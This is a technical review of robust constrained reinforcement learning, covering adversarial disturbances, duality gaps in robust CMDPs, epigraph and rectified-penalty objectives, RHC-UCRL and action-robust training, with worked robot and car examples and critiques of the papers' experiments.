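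Randomness helps the agent in the reward game but not in the safety game. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, and the adversary can block one without knowing which the robot will choose. An open route gives a reward of 10 and a blocked one gives 0. A robot that always takes the same route could earn 0, but one that chooses by coin toss earns 5 on average, whichever route is blocked. If a blocked route meant a collision, choosing at random would not help, because the safety value depends on the worst path that can occur, however unlikely. Li and colleagues therefore let the task policy be random but restrict the safety policy to fixed choices.

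Li and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, alternating between the two games converges to the best task policy and the safest safety policy. In that setting, a program could also compute the full robust invariant set before considering reward. They advise against this order for neural networks, because the safety critic would learn from different states than the task policy visits.

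DRAC has eight networks. Below, ν_r is the reward-minimizing adversary and ν_c the cost-maximizing one.

| Network | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Task policy π | actions with a high return that satisfy the constraint; the designer deploys this policy |
| Safety policy π_h | the action with the highest safety value |
| Adversary ν_r | disturbances that lower the return |
| Adversary ν_c | disturbances that lower the safety value |
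| Two reward critics Q | the return after an action and a disturbance, if π and ν_r continue from there |
| Safety critic Q_h | the safety value after an action and a disturbance, if π_h and ν_c continue from there |
| Multiplier network λ(s) | the price of unsafe actions in each state |

The algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, a standard method that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Apart from this bonus, the task policy maximizes the average over recorded states of

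Q(s, a, d_r) + λ(s) · Q_h(s, a, d_c),

where d_r comes from ν_r and d_c from ν_c. The critics thus judge the same action against two different disturbances. In the example, this means a reward of 4, from A, and a cost of 12, from B. No single disturbance produces that pair, but each number is a correct limit on what can happen.

To collect data, the agent acts with its task policy, and at each step a randomly chosen adversary applies its disturbance. The critics can learn from this mixture because they take the disturbance as an input. Whichever adversary acted in the recorded step, the reward critics' training targets use ν_r to choose the next disturbance, and the safety critic's targets use ν_c.

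The mixture does affect which states the agent visits. If a fair coin toss picks the adversary at each step, the chance that ν_c acts for ten given steps in a row is about one in a thousand. States that the agent reaches only when ν_c acts for many consecutive steps are therefore rare in the data, and the safety critic has to extrapolate there. Choosing one adversary for a whole episode would avoid this.

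The multiplier network has a separate rule for hopeless states, where even the safety policy can't stay safe according to the safety critic. In these states, training pulls λ(s) directly towards its upper limit. The printed pseudocode adds the gradient of the multiplier's loss where it should subtract it, which would increase the penalty on safe actions and push λ(s) away from its limit in hopeless states.

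A subtler weakness is that ν_c learns to attack the safety policy, but the critic uses ν_c's disturbance to evaluate the task policy. Suppose a car is in the middle of a lane with 1 m of room on each side, and the adversary can push it 0.5 m either way. The safety policy drives straight, so both pushes are equally bad for it and ν_c may settle on the push to the left. The task policy moves 0.7 m to the right. With a push to the left, the car ends up 0.2 m right of centre, with 0.8 m to spare. A push to the right would put it 0.2 m outside the lane, but the critic's estimate for this state leaves out that push. The theory avoids this problem by taking the worst disturbance for each action separately.

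### The tests on a cart, a car and a walker

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated tasks. The agent's controls range from −1 to 1 in CartPole and RacingCar.

| Task | Goal | Constraint | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | move a cart to a target position quickly | pole within 0.2 radians of upright | sideways force on the cart, −0.5 to 0.5 |
| RacingCar | follow the edge of a marked area quickly and accurately | stay between two boundary lines | two components, each −0.25 to 0.25 |
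| Walker2D | walk far with little effort | torso angle within 0.25 of upright, height 1.0 to 1.8 | six force components on the torso and both feet; no limit stated |

Li and colleagues let episodes continue after a violation because they wanted the agents to learn safety only from the margin h. Many simulations end the episode at a violation, which teaches even an agent without a constraint to avoid violations, because it loses all later reward. Two of the agents had no constraint and instead received a bonus for every safe step.

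Each agent trained with five random seeds and faced three conditions: no disturbance, DRAC's cost-maximizing adversary and DRAC's reward-minimizing adversary. The paper reports the results as curves, so the table shows only whether the agents stayed safe.

| Agent | Adversary in training | Safe without disturbance | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for safe steps | none | no | no |
| Bonus for safe steps | reward-minimizing | no | no |
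| Lagrange multiplier | none | yes | no |
| Safety value that assumes no disturbance | none | yes | no |
| DRAC without ν_r | cost-maximizing | yes | yes |
| DRAC | both | yes | yes |

The two constrained agents trained without disturbances were safe only when undisturbed. Both adversaries made them violate their constraints, including the one that only tried to lower their reward. So low reward and high cost must sometimes go together in these tasks, unlike in the A and B example.

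DRAC without ν_r stayed safe under the reward-minimizing attack, which it had not seen in training. This is expected of an agent trained against the worst case, because the attack used the same kind of force as the training adversary and differed only in the pattern of pushes. The result therefore does not show that the agent would stay safe under disturbances of a different kind or size. The full algorithm had a considerably higher return, as one would expect from an agent that also trains against low-reward disturbances.

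DRAC also earned more reward than the two constrained agents when there were no disturbances. Perhaps training with disturbances helped it explore, as it may have helped the walkers of Pinto and colleagues. Robustness itself can't explain the difference. The agent with the undisturbed safety value has a looser constraint and optimizes for these conditions, so with perfect training it would earn at least as much as DRAC.

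The main weakness of the tests is that both adversaries came from DRAC's own training. The other agents' failures are still convincing, because adversaries trained to exploit them might have made them do even worse. But the test was easier for DRAC, whose policy had already learned to counter these two adversaries. Training new adversaries against the finished policies would have been a fairer test of both versions, but Li and colleagues did not do this. They also did not test a properly constrained agent with only a reward-minimizing adversary, so how it would fare remains open. The only agent trained with that adversary alone had a bonus in place of a constraint, and it violated the rules as heavily as its counterpart without an adversary.

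### Comparing the aims directly

Bossens's test of the three sorted lists, which differ only in what they rank, comes closest to a direct comparison. The list for the shared objective scored best in three of the five tests, and the cost list scored best in the other two. The reward list came last in three tests, though a few very bad runs probably explain much of its deficit on the first grid.

In the inventory task, however, the cost list came last, behind even the constrained agent trained without a worst case. This may be because an adversary that controls only the next stock level has little influence on how many goods the agent buys above the limit.

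Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots support the same conclusion as the grid experiments, since violations fell clearly only when the worst case covered the cost. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for attacks on observations. An attack known for lowering reward hardly raised the cost of most agents, while attacks that maximized cost or reward raised it far more. Bossens and Nitanda's later experiments use only a shared adversary, so none of these comparisons includes a design with two separate learned adversaries.

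## Why can the Lagrangian method fail against an adversary, and what replaces it?

Even with the right adversaries, training can end at the wrong policy if the objective is wrong. The Lagrange multiplier λ is reliable only under strong duality, meaning that the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal value. An adversary can break strong duality, and then no value of λ leads to the best permitted policy, however well the agent, the adversary and the multiplier are trained.

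### Why one price is enough in an ordinary CMDP

With a fixed transition kernel, a policy's return and cost depend only on its visit shares, the fractions of discounted time it spends on each action in each state. If d(s, a) denotes these fractions, then

J_r = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

and the same formula with c gives J_c. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies. Its visit shares are then the average of theirs. With a fixed kernel, some memoryless policy always has exactly these shares, because it can take each action in each state as often as the coin-tossing agent does there on average. Memoryless policies therefore reach every combination of return and cost that lies between two combinations they already reach, which makes the set of combinations convex. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, name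 this convexity and Slater's condition as the basis of strong duality.

Convexity is needed because λ penalizes every unit of cost equally. If the curve of best return against cost budget never gets steeper as the budget grows, a straight line can touch it from above at any budget, and the slope of that line is the right λ. If the curve gets steeper somewhere, a line above it can touch only the two ends of a stretch around that point, and no λ leads to the policies in between.

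### A door that sticks

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves with a two-state example that a robust CMDP can have a duality gap, a difference between the optimal primal and dual values. The illustration below has the same transitions but simpler numbers.

A courier robot stands in a depot. At each step it either waits or tries the door, which opens with probability q. If the door opens, the robot spends the next step in the street, where it earns a reward of 5 and incurs a cost of 3, and then returns to the depot. The discount factor is 0.5 and the budget is 1. If the robot tries the door with probability x, its expected totals are

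J_r = 10xq / (2 + xq) and J_c = 6xq / (2 + xq).

Now an adversary can set q anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The return is lowest when the door sticks (q = 0.5), and the cost is highest when it always opens (q = 1). The worst-case return is therefore 10x/(4 + x) and the worst-case cost is 6x/(2 + x). The budget allows x up to 0.4, which gives a worst-case return of 0.91.

The Lagrangian problem has a value of 1, at λ = 1. There, always waiting and always trying the door both score 1, while the correct policy, x = 0.4, scores only 0.91. The robot never leaves the depot if λ is slightly higher, and always tries the door if it is slightly lower, for a worst-case cost of 2. The speed example was easier because every speed was equally good at the critical multiplier. Here the policy the designer wants scores worse than both extremes, so training moves away from it.

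### What causes the gap?

Explanations of this failure often conflate the fact that the worst cases for reward and cost differ with the fact that the reachable combinations of return and cost no longer form a convex set. We can test the two separately with the door example.

If the two worst cases coincide, there is no gap. For any fixed q, the return is 5/3 of the cost, so the combinations of return and cost lie on a straight line.

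But the gap also closes if the worst cases still differ and the robot can choose its behavior at random. Suppose that before each episode it decides, with equal probability, either to try the door at every opportunity or to wait throughout. Its worst-case return and worst-case cost are each half of 2, so it earns 1 within a budget of 1. This return equals the value of the Lagrangian problem.

A memoryless robot can't copy this behaviour, because the probability with which it should try depends on how often the door opens. It has to try with probability 0.4 to match the coin-tossing robot's cost when the door always opens, but with probability 0.44 to match its return when the door opens half the time. An ordinary CMDP has only one kernel, so a single memoryless policy can match both cost and return.

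The coin toss works for any uncertainty set. When an agent mixes two policies, the adversary can't force the return below the average of the two policies' worst-case returns, or the cost above the average of their worst-case costs. The curve of return against budget therefore never gets steeper, and with Slater's condition strong duality holds. According to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, researchers have also recovered strong duality for restricted policy classes, and the work it cites treats a finite set of policies. If the agent may choose at random from such a set, finding the best probabilities is a linear program, which computers solve easily. The drawback is that the coin-tossing robot has a cost of 2 in half of its episodes when the door always opens.

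Wang and colleagues instead trace the problem to the set of visit shares that policies produce, each under its own worst kernel. They prove that this set can be non-convex because the worst kernel can change with the policy. Non-convexity invalidates the usual proof of strong duality, but it doesn't by itself create a duality gap. A gap can also occur without it, as in the door example, where neither the worst q for the return nor the worst q for the cost changes with the policy.

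Having different worst cases for return and cost also causes a second problem, which a coin flip doesn't fix. In an ordinary CMDP, one Bellman equation describes the value of the combined reward r − λc. In the robust version, the return comes from one kernel and the cost from another, so no single Bellman equation describes their combined value. Using one adversary for both restores the single equation, but that adversary may pick a disturbance that hides the violation, as in the example of the muddy and sloping routes.

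### When two gradients cancel

Wang and colleagues solve the Lagrangian problem despite the possible gap. They criticize the earlier methods of Russel and colleagues and of Mankowitz and colleagues, which estimate worst-case values but improve the policy with an ordinary policy gradient. That gradient does not account for how the worst kernel changes with the policy, so an update may not improve the worst case.

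Their own algorithm follows the true gradient of the worst-case return and cost. Its update of λ includes a small pull towards zero that fades during training. They prove that the algorithm comes within ε of a stationary point, where the gradients no longer move the policy or the multiplier, in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε takes 16 times as many updates. The policy exceeds its constraint by at most 2ε if λ ends below a preset upper limit.

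The experiments tested the new method on a random decision problem, a grid with holes in the ice and a small taxi task. The uncertainty set allowed the next state to be anything with a probability of 0.2 or 0.3. An ordinary multiplier method violated the constraint in the worst case. The new method and the earlier type of robust method both satisfied it, and the new one earned more reward.

A stationary point can be far from the best policy even when there is no duality gap, because the gradients of the return and the cost can conflict. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two kernels, one worst for the return and the other worst for the cost. A small move from a bad policy towards a good one improves the worst-case return but raises the worst-case cost. With λ =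 1, the two gradients cancel and the policy stops changing. If the numbers change slightly, the bad policy becomes a true local optimum, and gradient updates from nearby policies lead to it.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every discount factor γ. The loss in the Lagrangian objective is at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible return, which is about 17 percent for γ = 0.9.

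### Searching for the highest reachable return

Their remedy was to stop adding return and cost together. The designer sets a target return y and looks for a policy that minimizes the larger of two shortfalls, both under their worst kernels:

min over π of max{ y − J_r(π), J_c(π) − b }.

If the result is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within budget, and the designer raises y. Otherwise the designer lowers it. Each test halves the range of possible targets, so ten tests narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01. Mathematicians call this the epigraph form of the problem. It has the same solution as the original, with no duality gap. For the sticking door, a target of 1 fails and the search ends at 0.91, because any robot that gets closer to 1 exceeds its budget.

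Within each test, the policy follows the gradient of whichever shortfall is currently larger. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this avoids the conflict and comes within ε of the best policy after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. They presented it as the first algorithm with such a guarantee for robust CMDPs. In experiments on small random problems with five constraints and ten random seeds, it quickly found policies that stayed within budget and had a good return, while the multiplier method failed to do so in some settings.

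The guarantee is wrong, as an erratum to the paper now acknowledges. The two gradients are never combined while one shortfall is larger, but when the shortfalls are equal, any average of the two counts as a gradient of the maximum, and opposite gradients of equal size average to zero. The proof assumed that no average could be smaller than the smaller of the two gradients. Equal shortfalls are not rare, because both are usually zero at the best policy, so the gradients can cancel at the very policy the search is meant to find.

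Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give an example with three states, two actions, two possible kernels and no constraint, where the agent only minimizes its worst-case cost. Always choosing one action costs 0.505 and always choosing the other costs 0.1, but every small departure from the higher-cost policy raises the cost under one of the kernels. Gradient descent that starts at the higher-cost policy therefore stays there if its step size is small.

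They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even if the adversary chooses the worst distribution separately for each state and action. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in their size. Without a constraint, the same kind of uncertainty set is easy to handle. The constraint makes the problem hard because the maximum above lets the adversary choose between attacking the return and attacking the budget. That choice applies to the whole run and can't vary from state to state, so the step-by-step recursion no longer works.

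Gradient descent finds a nearly optimal policy if every policy has a unique worst kernel. In the epigraph form, this condition fails if a policy has equal shortfalls but different worst kernels for return and cost, so differing worst cases are a problem here too.

The bisection is still valid if each test is solved accurately. The experimental results also hold, but they come from problems with few states.

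### Fixed objectives without a search

Solving the whole problem again for each target is slow. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) avoids the search by replacing the moving target with a fixed scale β. The method shifts all rewards to be zero or negative, and the agent then minimizes the larger of −J_r/β and J_c − b. The peak-cost method borrowed this objective and uses the same kind of shift. According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 method has a convergence rate for finite sets of states and actions. Because of the hardness result, such a rate must either exclude some problems or contain constants that can become very large.

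Another option keeps the price λ but charges it only for cost above the budget. With [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, the agent solves

max over π, min over ν, of J_r(π, ν) − λ[J_c(π, ν) − b]₊.

This is a rectified penalty with a large λ that stays fixed during training. Unlike the ordinary Lagrangian, it gives the agent no credit for unused budget. The ordinary Lagrangian's credit of λ per unused unit is how a robot that never left the depot could score 1.

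A short proof bounds the violation. Suppose that some policy π_f stays within budget against every adversary and that rewards are never negative. The penalty for π_f is always zero, so its score is its worst-case return, which is at least zero. The best policy for the penalized objective, π̂, must score at least as high. So for every adversary ν,

J_r(π̂, ν) − λ[J_c(π̂, ν) − b]₊ ≥ 0.

Dividing by λ shows that π̂ exceeds the budget by at most J_r(π̂, ν)/λ, which is at most the largest possible return divided by λ. This bound holds for every adversary, including the one that raises the cost most. The same comparison with the best policy that is always within budget shows that π̂'s worst-case return is at least as high as that policy's. This objective needs only one adversary, because for a large λ any substantial violation outweighs whatever reward the adversary could take away.

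The table shows the exact solution of each objective for the sticking door.

| Objective | Chance of trying the door | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost (budget 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem, or epigraph form | 0.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Lagrangian, λ just above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lagrangian, λ just below 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Larger of two terms, β = 200 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Rectified penalty, λ = 10 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
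| Rectified penalty, λ = 100 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

Both fixed objectives allow a little extra cost in exchange for a little extra return, and the excess cost shrinks as β or λ grows. A designer who needs to meet the original budget exactly can train with a slightly smaller one. A very large λ makes the objective extremely steep just above the budget and flat below it, which is difficult for gradient methods. The hardness result still applies, because a large enough λ makes the penalized problem nearly the same as the original.

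### RHC-UCRL: learning the dynamics as well

All the methods above assume that the designer knows the uncertainty set or can at least evaluate the worst case. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh combine the rectified penalty with dynamics the agent must learn. Their algorithm, Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning (RHC-UCRL), extends the 2021 method in which the adversary pushed the hopper and the walker at the torso. The next state is an unknown function f(s, a, d) plus random noise.

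The program fits a model to the data collected so far. The model predicts the next state and gives an error band around the prediction, which is wide where data are scarce. Any function that stays inside the band counts as a plausible model. An extra policy η, with outputs between −1 and 1, decides for each state where inside the band the next state falls. The estimate of the return or cost is optimistic if η is trained to help the agent and pessimistic if it is trained to hurt the agent.

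Each episode has four steps:

1. The agent chooses the policy π_t with the best penalized score against its worst adversary, using the optimistic estimates.
2. The adversary chooses the policy ν_t that minimizes the penalized score of π_t, using the pessimistic estimates.
3. The two policies play one episode in the real environment.
4. The program adds the new data and refits the model.

Optimism makes the agent explore. It tries policies that might be good, and when one turns out not to be, the data narrow the confidence band that made it look good. The agent is also optimistic about cost, so it may exceed its budget while it learns, which limits where it can be trained.

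The paper proves bounds on two running totals over T episodes. The regret adds up how far the worst-case return of each π_t falls short of that of the best robustly safe policy. The violation adds up the excess cost of each episode. Episodes below the budget don't offset episodes above it, unlike in many earlier analyses, where an agent could alternate between safe and unsafe policies and have a total of zero. Both bounds have the form

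constant · β_T^H · C^H · H^1.5 · √(T Γ_T),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, β_T sets the width of the error band, and Γ_T measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. If the total grows more slowly than T, the average per episode goes to zero.

The √T in this formula understates the growth, because λ also grows with T. The theorem sets λ = T^κ with κ between 0 and 1/2, and λ is part of the constant in the regret bound, so the regret grows roughly as T^(1/2+κ). The violation bound contains a factor (1 + α), where α includes the excess of about 1/λ per episode that the penalty always permits. Over T episodes this adds up to T^(1−κ). A larger κ therefore reduces the violation but increases the regret. At κ = 1/4 both grow as T^(3/4), if β_T and Γ_T grow only slowly. Halving the average violation then takes 16 times as many episodes.

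The factor C^H is a bigger problem. C is

(1 + L_f + 2L_σ) · √(1 + L_π² + L_ν²),

where each L limits how fast a function can change: the dynamics, the model's error band, the agent's policy and the adversary's policy. A small error in the predicted state can grow at every step, and C limits the growth per step. If L_f, L_π and L_ν are 1 and L_σ is 0, then C is about 3.5. An episode of 10 steps gives a factor of about 250,000, and one of 20 steps gives 60 billion. For the 500 steps of a CartPole episode, the factor has about 270 digits. The bound is therefore informative only for very short episodes, a weakness it shares with the bound for the unconstrained method.

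The violation bound also counts excess cost only against ν_t, the adversary that actually played, not the worst one. This is probably harmless if step 2 is solved exactly. If some other adversary could cause an excess of v, then ν_t, which minimizes the pessimistic penalized score, must have a predicted excess of at least v − R/λ, where R is the largest return. With a large λ, ν_t therefore causes almost as much excess cost as the worst adversary, apart from errors in the model.

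But the theory assumes exact solutions to steps 1 and 2, which Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh call hard to solve directly. Their program approximates the solutions with neural networks, trained by gradient steps on an optimistic and a pessimistic critic. The theorem bounds the number of episodes but not the computation in each, and such a nested problem may well be intractable in general.

### Two tests and one baseline

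The experiments cover two small control tasks. In CartPole, the adversary disturbs the speeds of the cart and the pole, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a budget of 30. RHC-UCRL reached a return near the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within budget. In Pendulum, the adversary disturbs the angle and its speed, and each step with the pendulum's height below 0.7 adds 1 to the cost. RHC-UCRL again stayed within budget but had a lower return than the comparison method.

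The only comparison method was the unconstrained predecessor, which persistently exceeded the budget in both tasks. An agent trained without the cost will often do that, so the comparison shows that the penalty has an effect but not that it works better than a multiplier. Comparing the method with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier trained against the same adversary would have tested the paper's central argument. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh left out the other robust constrained methods because those use uncertainty sets rather than an explicit adversary.

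In CartPole, the constrained agent also earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained one throughout training. The constraint probably helped it learn, because staying near the centre keeps the cart from reaching the end of the track, which would end the episode.

The penalty weights, 30 for CartPole and 50 for Pendulum, came from tuning rather than from the theory. With a largest return of 500 and λ = 30, the proof above allows the cost to exceed the budget of 30 by up to 17. The safety measured in CartPole is therefore due more to how training went than to the guarantee.

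### Was it the first?

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained constrained agents against adversaries that applied forces, and Bossens trained an adversary that chose the next-state probabilities under a cost budget. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh believe that theirs is the first study of safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics, but that claim is too broad given this earlier work.

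The paper also claims the first guarantees of sublinear regret and constraint violation in this setting, and this claim holds up better. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the closest competing result. It studies a constrained zero-sum game in which neither player initially knows the dynamics, and proves that both regret and violation grow as √T. Its bound grows linearly with episode length, whereas the RHC-UCRL bound grows exponentially.

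Ding and colleagues assume a much weaker opponent, though. Each player has its own states and its own transition kernel, so the opponent can't affect the agent's state. The players affect each other only through the reward and a budget that restricts them both. The set of visit shares each player can achieve is therefore convex whatever the other does, so the Lagrangian method still works. Ding and colleagues also let safe episodes offset unsafe ones when they measure violation.

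Bossens and Nitanda had already proved a convergence rate in 2025 for training an agent, an adversary and a multiplier together, but their result assumes a given uncertainty set. RHC-UCRL is easier to defend as new for combining an adversary that changes the next state, dynamics the agent has to learn, and a violation total in which safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones.

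## How are action perturbations and actuator faults handled?

An adversary can corrupt the agent's commands without changing the robot or its surroundings. The motors then do something other than what the policy chose, as they would with a slipping gear or a weak battery. The designer doesn't have to decide where forces act or which parameters vary, because the adversary uses the robot's existing actuators.

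### Two ways to corrupt a command

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two games of this kind. Both have a strength α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic game, the robot executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action with probability α, so the executed action comes from the mixture

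(1 − α) π(a | s) + α ν(a | s).

In the noisy game, the robot always executes a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action d:

executed action = (1 − α) a + α d.

In both games, the agent maximizes its worst-case return, as in the game of Pinto and colleagues.

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic game to a sudden disturbance, such as somebody pushing the robot, and the noisy game to a steady one, such as extra weight. For example, the 1.25 kg block that the agent assumes is 1 kg accelerates as if the push u were only 0.8u. A noisy adversary with α = 0.1 produces the same effect by choosing d = −u, because 0.9u − 0.1u = 0.8u. It can do this for every push, unlike the adversary with a fixed force limit.

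The games also differ in whether the agent benefits from acting at random. Suppose a robot must pass a post on either side. Its command runs from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), its reward is its distance from the post, and α is 0.5. In the noisy game, the adversary can answer any fixed command a with d = −a, and the robot hits the post. If the robot instead chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does. In the probabilistic game, the fixed command 1 already earns 0.5, and randomizing does not improve on this because the robot executes either its own command or the adversary's, never a blend of the two.

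Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic game always has an optimal deterministic policy, while the noisy game may not. They also prove "strong duality" for the probabilistic game, meaning that its value is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first, but this result does not cover Lagrange multipliers.

The probabilistic game is a special case of a robust Markov decision process. Its uncertainty set contains every kernel that results from taking the agent's action with probability 1 − α and some adversary's action with probability α. This set is rectangular, so the worst case can be computed step by step. The designer specifies only α, not a collection of kernels, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the set cannot represent every disturbance.

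### Results on simulated robots in 2019 and 2020

The convergence proof applies to the probabilistic game with exact calculations. For simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues used neural networks and DDPG, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. They tuned the settings on the one-legged hopper and reused them for the other robots. The strength α was 0.1 in both games. The agent took ten learning steps for each adversary step in the probabilistic game and one in the noisy game.

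On most robots, both kinds of robust training beat ordinary DDPG when the tests changed the robot's mass or replaced some actions with random ones. Both also gave higher returns without any disturbance. Tessler and colleagues interpret this as regularization, a restriction during training that keeps a network from fitting the details of its data too closely.

A further experiment tested whether the gain came from the robust objective or from the adversary's interference during data collection. It kept the objective but removed the interference. In the noisy game, most of the gain remained, so it came from the objective. In the probabilistic game, the gain required both. The adversary's actions probably helped the agent explore, since the probabilistic agents also beat the baseline without the random noise that DDPG normally adds for exploration.

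On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic agent did worse than the ordinary one. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from the hopper didn't suit this task, or that a strong adversary makes balancing impossible. Training the adversary more than the agent also lowered performance, although in theory the order should not matter in the probabilistic game.

*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tested an outcome closer to safety, because the agent had to land a spacecraft without crashing. Without using the reward, the attack shifted the engine commands towards actions to which the agent's own policy gave low probability, with a limit on the total shift. On a scale where scores below 1 mean a crash or a flight out of the frame, the ordinary agent averaged 2.21 without attacks and 0.74 with them.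 The agent trained under attack averaged 2.21 without attacks and 2.39 with them. When the limit let the attack spread more evenly over both engines, training under attack lowered the score without attacks to 1.74.

### Computing the worst perturbation instead of learning it

Finding the worst perturbation for a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, so training an adversary takes extra data and computation. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) use no adversary network. When the agent chooses action a, the robot executes a + δ, where the perturbation δ may change each motor's command by at most ε. They set ε between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the task. If commands range from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.2 is a fifth of the strongest command.

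Their method trains an extra critic, Q_adv(s, a), which estimates the return if the robot executes a now and meets the worst perturbations from the next step on. Its training target is

r(s, a) + γ · min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ), where a′ = π(s′).

The program approximates the minimum by taking a few gradient steps that lower the critic's value while keeping δ within its limits. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates lead to the true worst-case return, that no policy update lowers this return in any state, and that the procedure converges to the best policy.

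The neural network version departs from this theory in two ways. It trains the policy on a weighted average of Q_adv and an ordinary critic, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy does not optimize purely for the worst case. The agent also collects its data without perturbations, so Q_adv has to extrapolate to states that only a long run of perturbed steps would reach.

When the gradients of the two critics conflict, the program removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. On the hopper, the return under one of the attacks was 2554 with this correction and 1025 without it. The correction does not help if the gradients are exactly opposite, because it removes both entirely.

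The table shows results on four simulated robots, with at least ten training runs per method. The first number is the return without a disturbance. The number in brackets is the return under the strongest attack, which used a new Q_adv trained for each finished policy.

| Robot | Ordinary training (TD3) | Random action noise in training | Learned adversary of Tessler and colleagues | Worst perturbation from the critic |
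|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 5548 (719) | 5330 (2130) | 705 (56) | 6228 (2853) |
| Two-legged walker | 3953 (740) | 3830 (1064) | 2616 (1070) | 4725 (1172) |
| Hopper | 3155 (621) | 2887 (778) | 2865 (806) | 3618 (914) |
| Half-cheetah | 9745 (2941) | 11167 (2902) | 1461 (676) | 12088 (3228) |

The new method scores highest in every comparison, but under the strongest attack on the walker and the hopper, its lead over the other robust methods is smaller than the reported uncertainty. Its policies also lose 54 to 75 percent of their return under this attack.

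The learned adversary does much worse here than in 2019. Its undisturbed return is lower than that of ordinary training on every robot, even though Nie and colleagues report the better of the two games for each entry. Part of the gap may come from the underlying algorithm, since Tessler and colleagues used DDPG for both their method and their baseline, and TD3 is an improved successor. Either way, the 2019 gain without disturbances doesn't seem to be a general property of action-robust training.

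### Adding a cost budget

None of these methods has a cost budget, and adding one can change which perturbation is worst. In the earlier example of a car 0.8 m from a wall, suppose the reward is the car's speed. An adversary that minimizes reward presses the brakes, which makes the car safer, whereas one that maximizes cost releases them.

The adversary can only issue commands that the agent's actuators allow. Suppose the policy controls only the brakes, with commands from 0 to 4 m/s². In the noisy game, the most harmful command is d = 0, which leaves at most (1 − α) · 4 m/s² of braking. With α = 0.5, the brakes work at half strength, and the top safe speed falls from 2.53 to √(2 · 2 · 0.8) = 1.79 m/s. A car that arrives at 2.53 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop but has only 0.8 m, so it hits the wall at 1.79 m/s.

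The effect of α depends on what the actuators can do. Unlike a strong outside push, this adversary can't move a parked car. But if a single command covers both the brakes and the engine, from −4 to 4 m/s², the same α = 0.5 lets the adversary accelerate and cancel the brakes entirely.

In the probabilistic game, the choice between an average budget and an every-step limit becomes critical. Suppose the policy sends a brake command every 0.1 seconds, and the adversary releases the brakes for that step with probability 0.1. A car at 2.53 m/s has no distance to spare, so one release causes a collision. A slower car can still stop in time after one or two releases.

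| Speed at 0.8 m | Releases the car can absorb | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.53 m/s | 0 | 52 percent |
| 2.16 m/s | 1 | at most 15 percent |
| 1.85 m/s | 2 | at most 2.6 percent |

If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, the car may arrive at 1.85 m/s. No speed above zero satisfies an every-step limit, because there is a tiny probability that the adversary releases the brakes at every step.

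The adversary can also use up the budget by itself. In a task with 1,000 steps, an α of 0.05 gives it about 50 actions per episode. If each incurred a cost of 1, the agent could not meet a budget of 40, however careful it was.

The method of Nie and colleagues could compute worst-case costs if a second critic, Q_c, had the target

c(s, a) + γ · max over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_c(s′, a′ + δ), where a′ = π(s′).

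Repeated updates of this critic converge for the same reason as those of the reward critic. The policy would then face two worst perturbations in each state, one for return and one for cost, so the problems with a single multiplier would remain. The weighted average with an ordinary critic would also have to be removed, because it can hide violations that occur under attack. For example, a policy with a cost of 6 when undisturbed and 14 under attack has an average cost of 10, which would satisfy a budget of 10 even though the policy exceeds that budget under attack.

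Several methods already combine parts of this problem:

- Queeney and Benosman's cost-maximizing adversary in effect played the probabilistic game with α = 0.05 against an agent with a cost budget, but nothing protected the return.
- Li, Hu and colleagues combined an every-step limit with an adversary that pushed the cart as the agent does, at half the strength.
- In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, the agent has a budget and faces an adversary, but in the experiments the adversary changes the state directly instead of the agent's commands.
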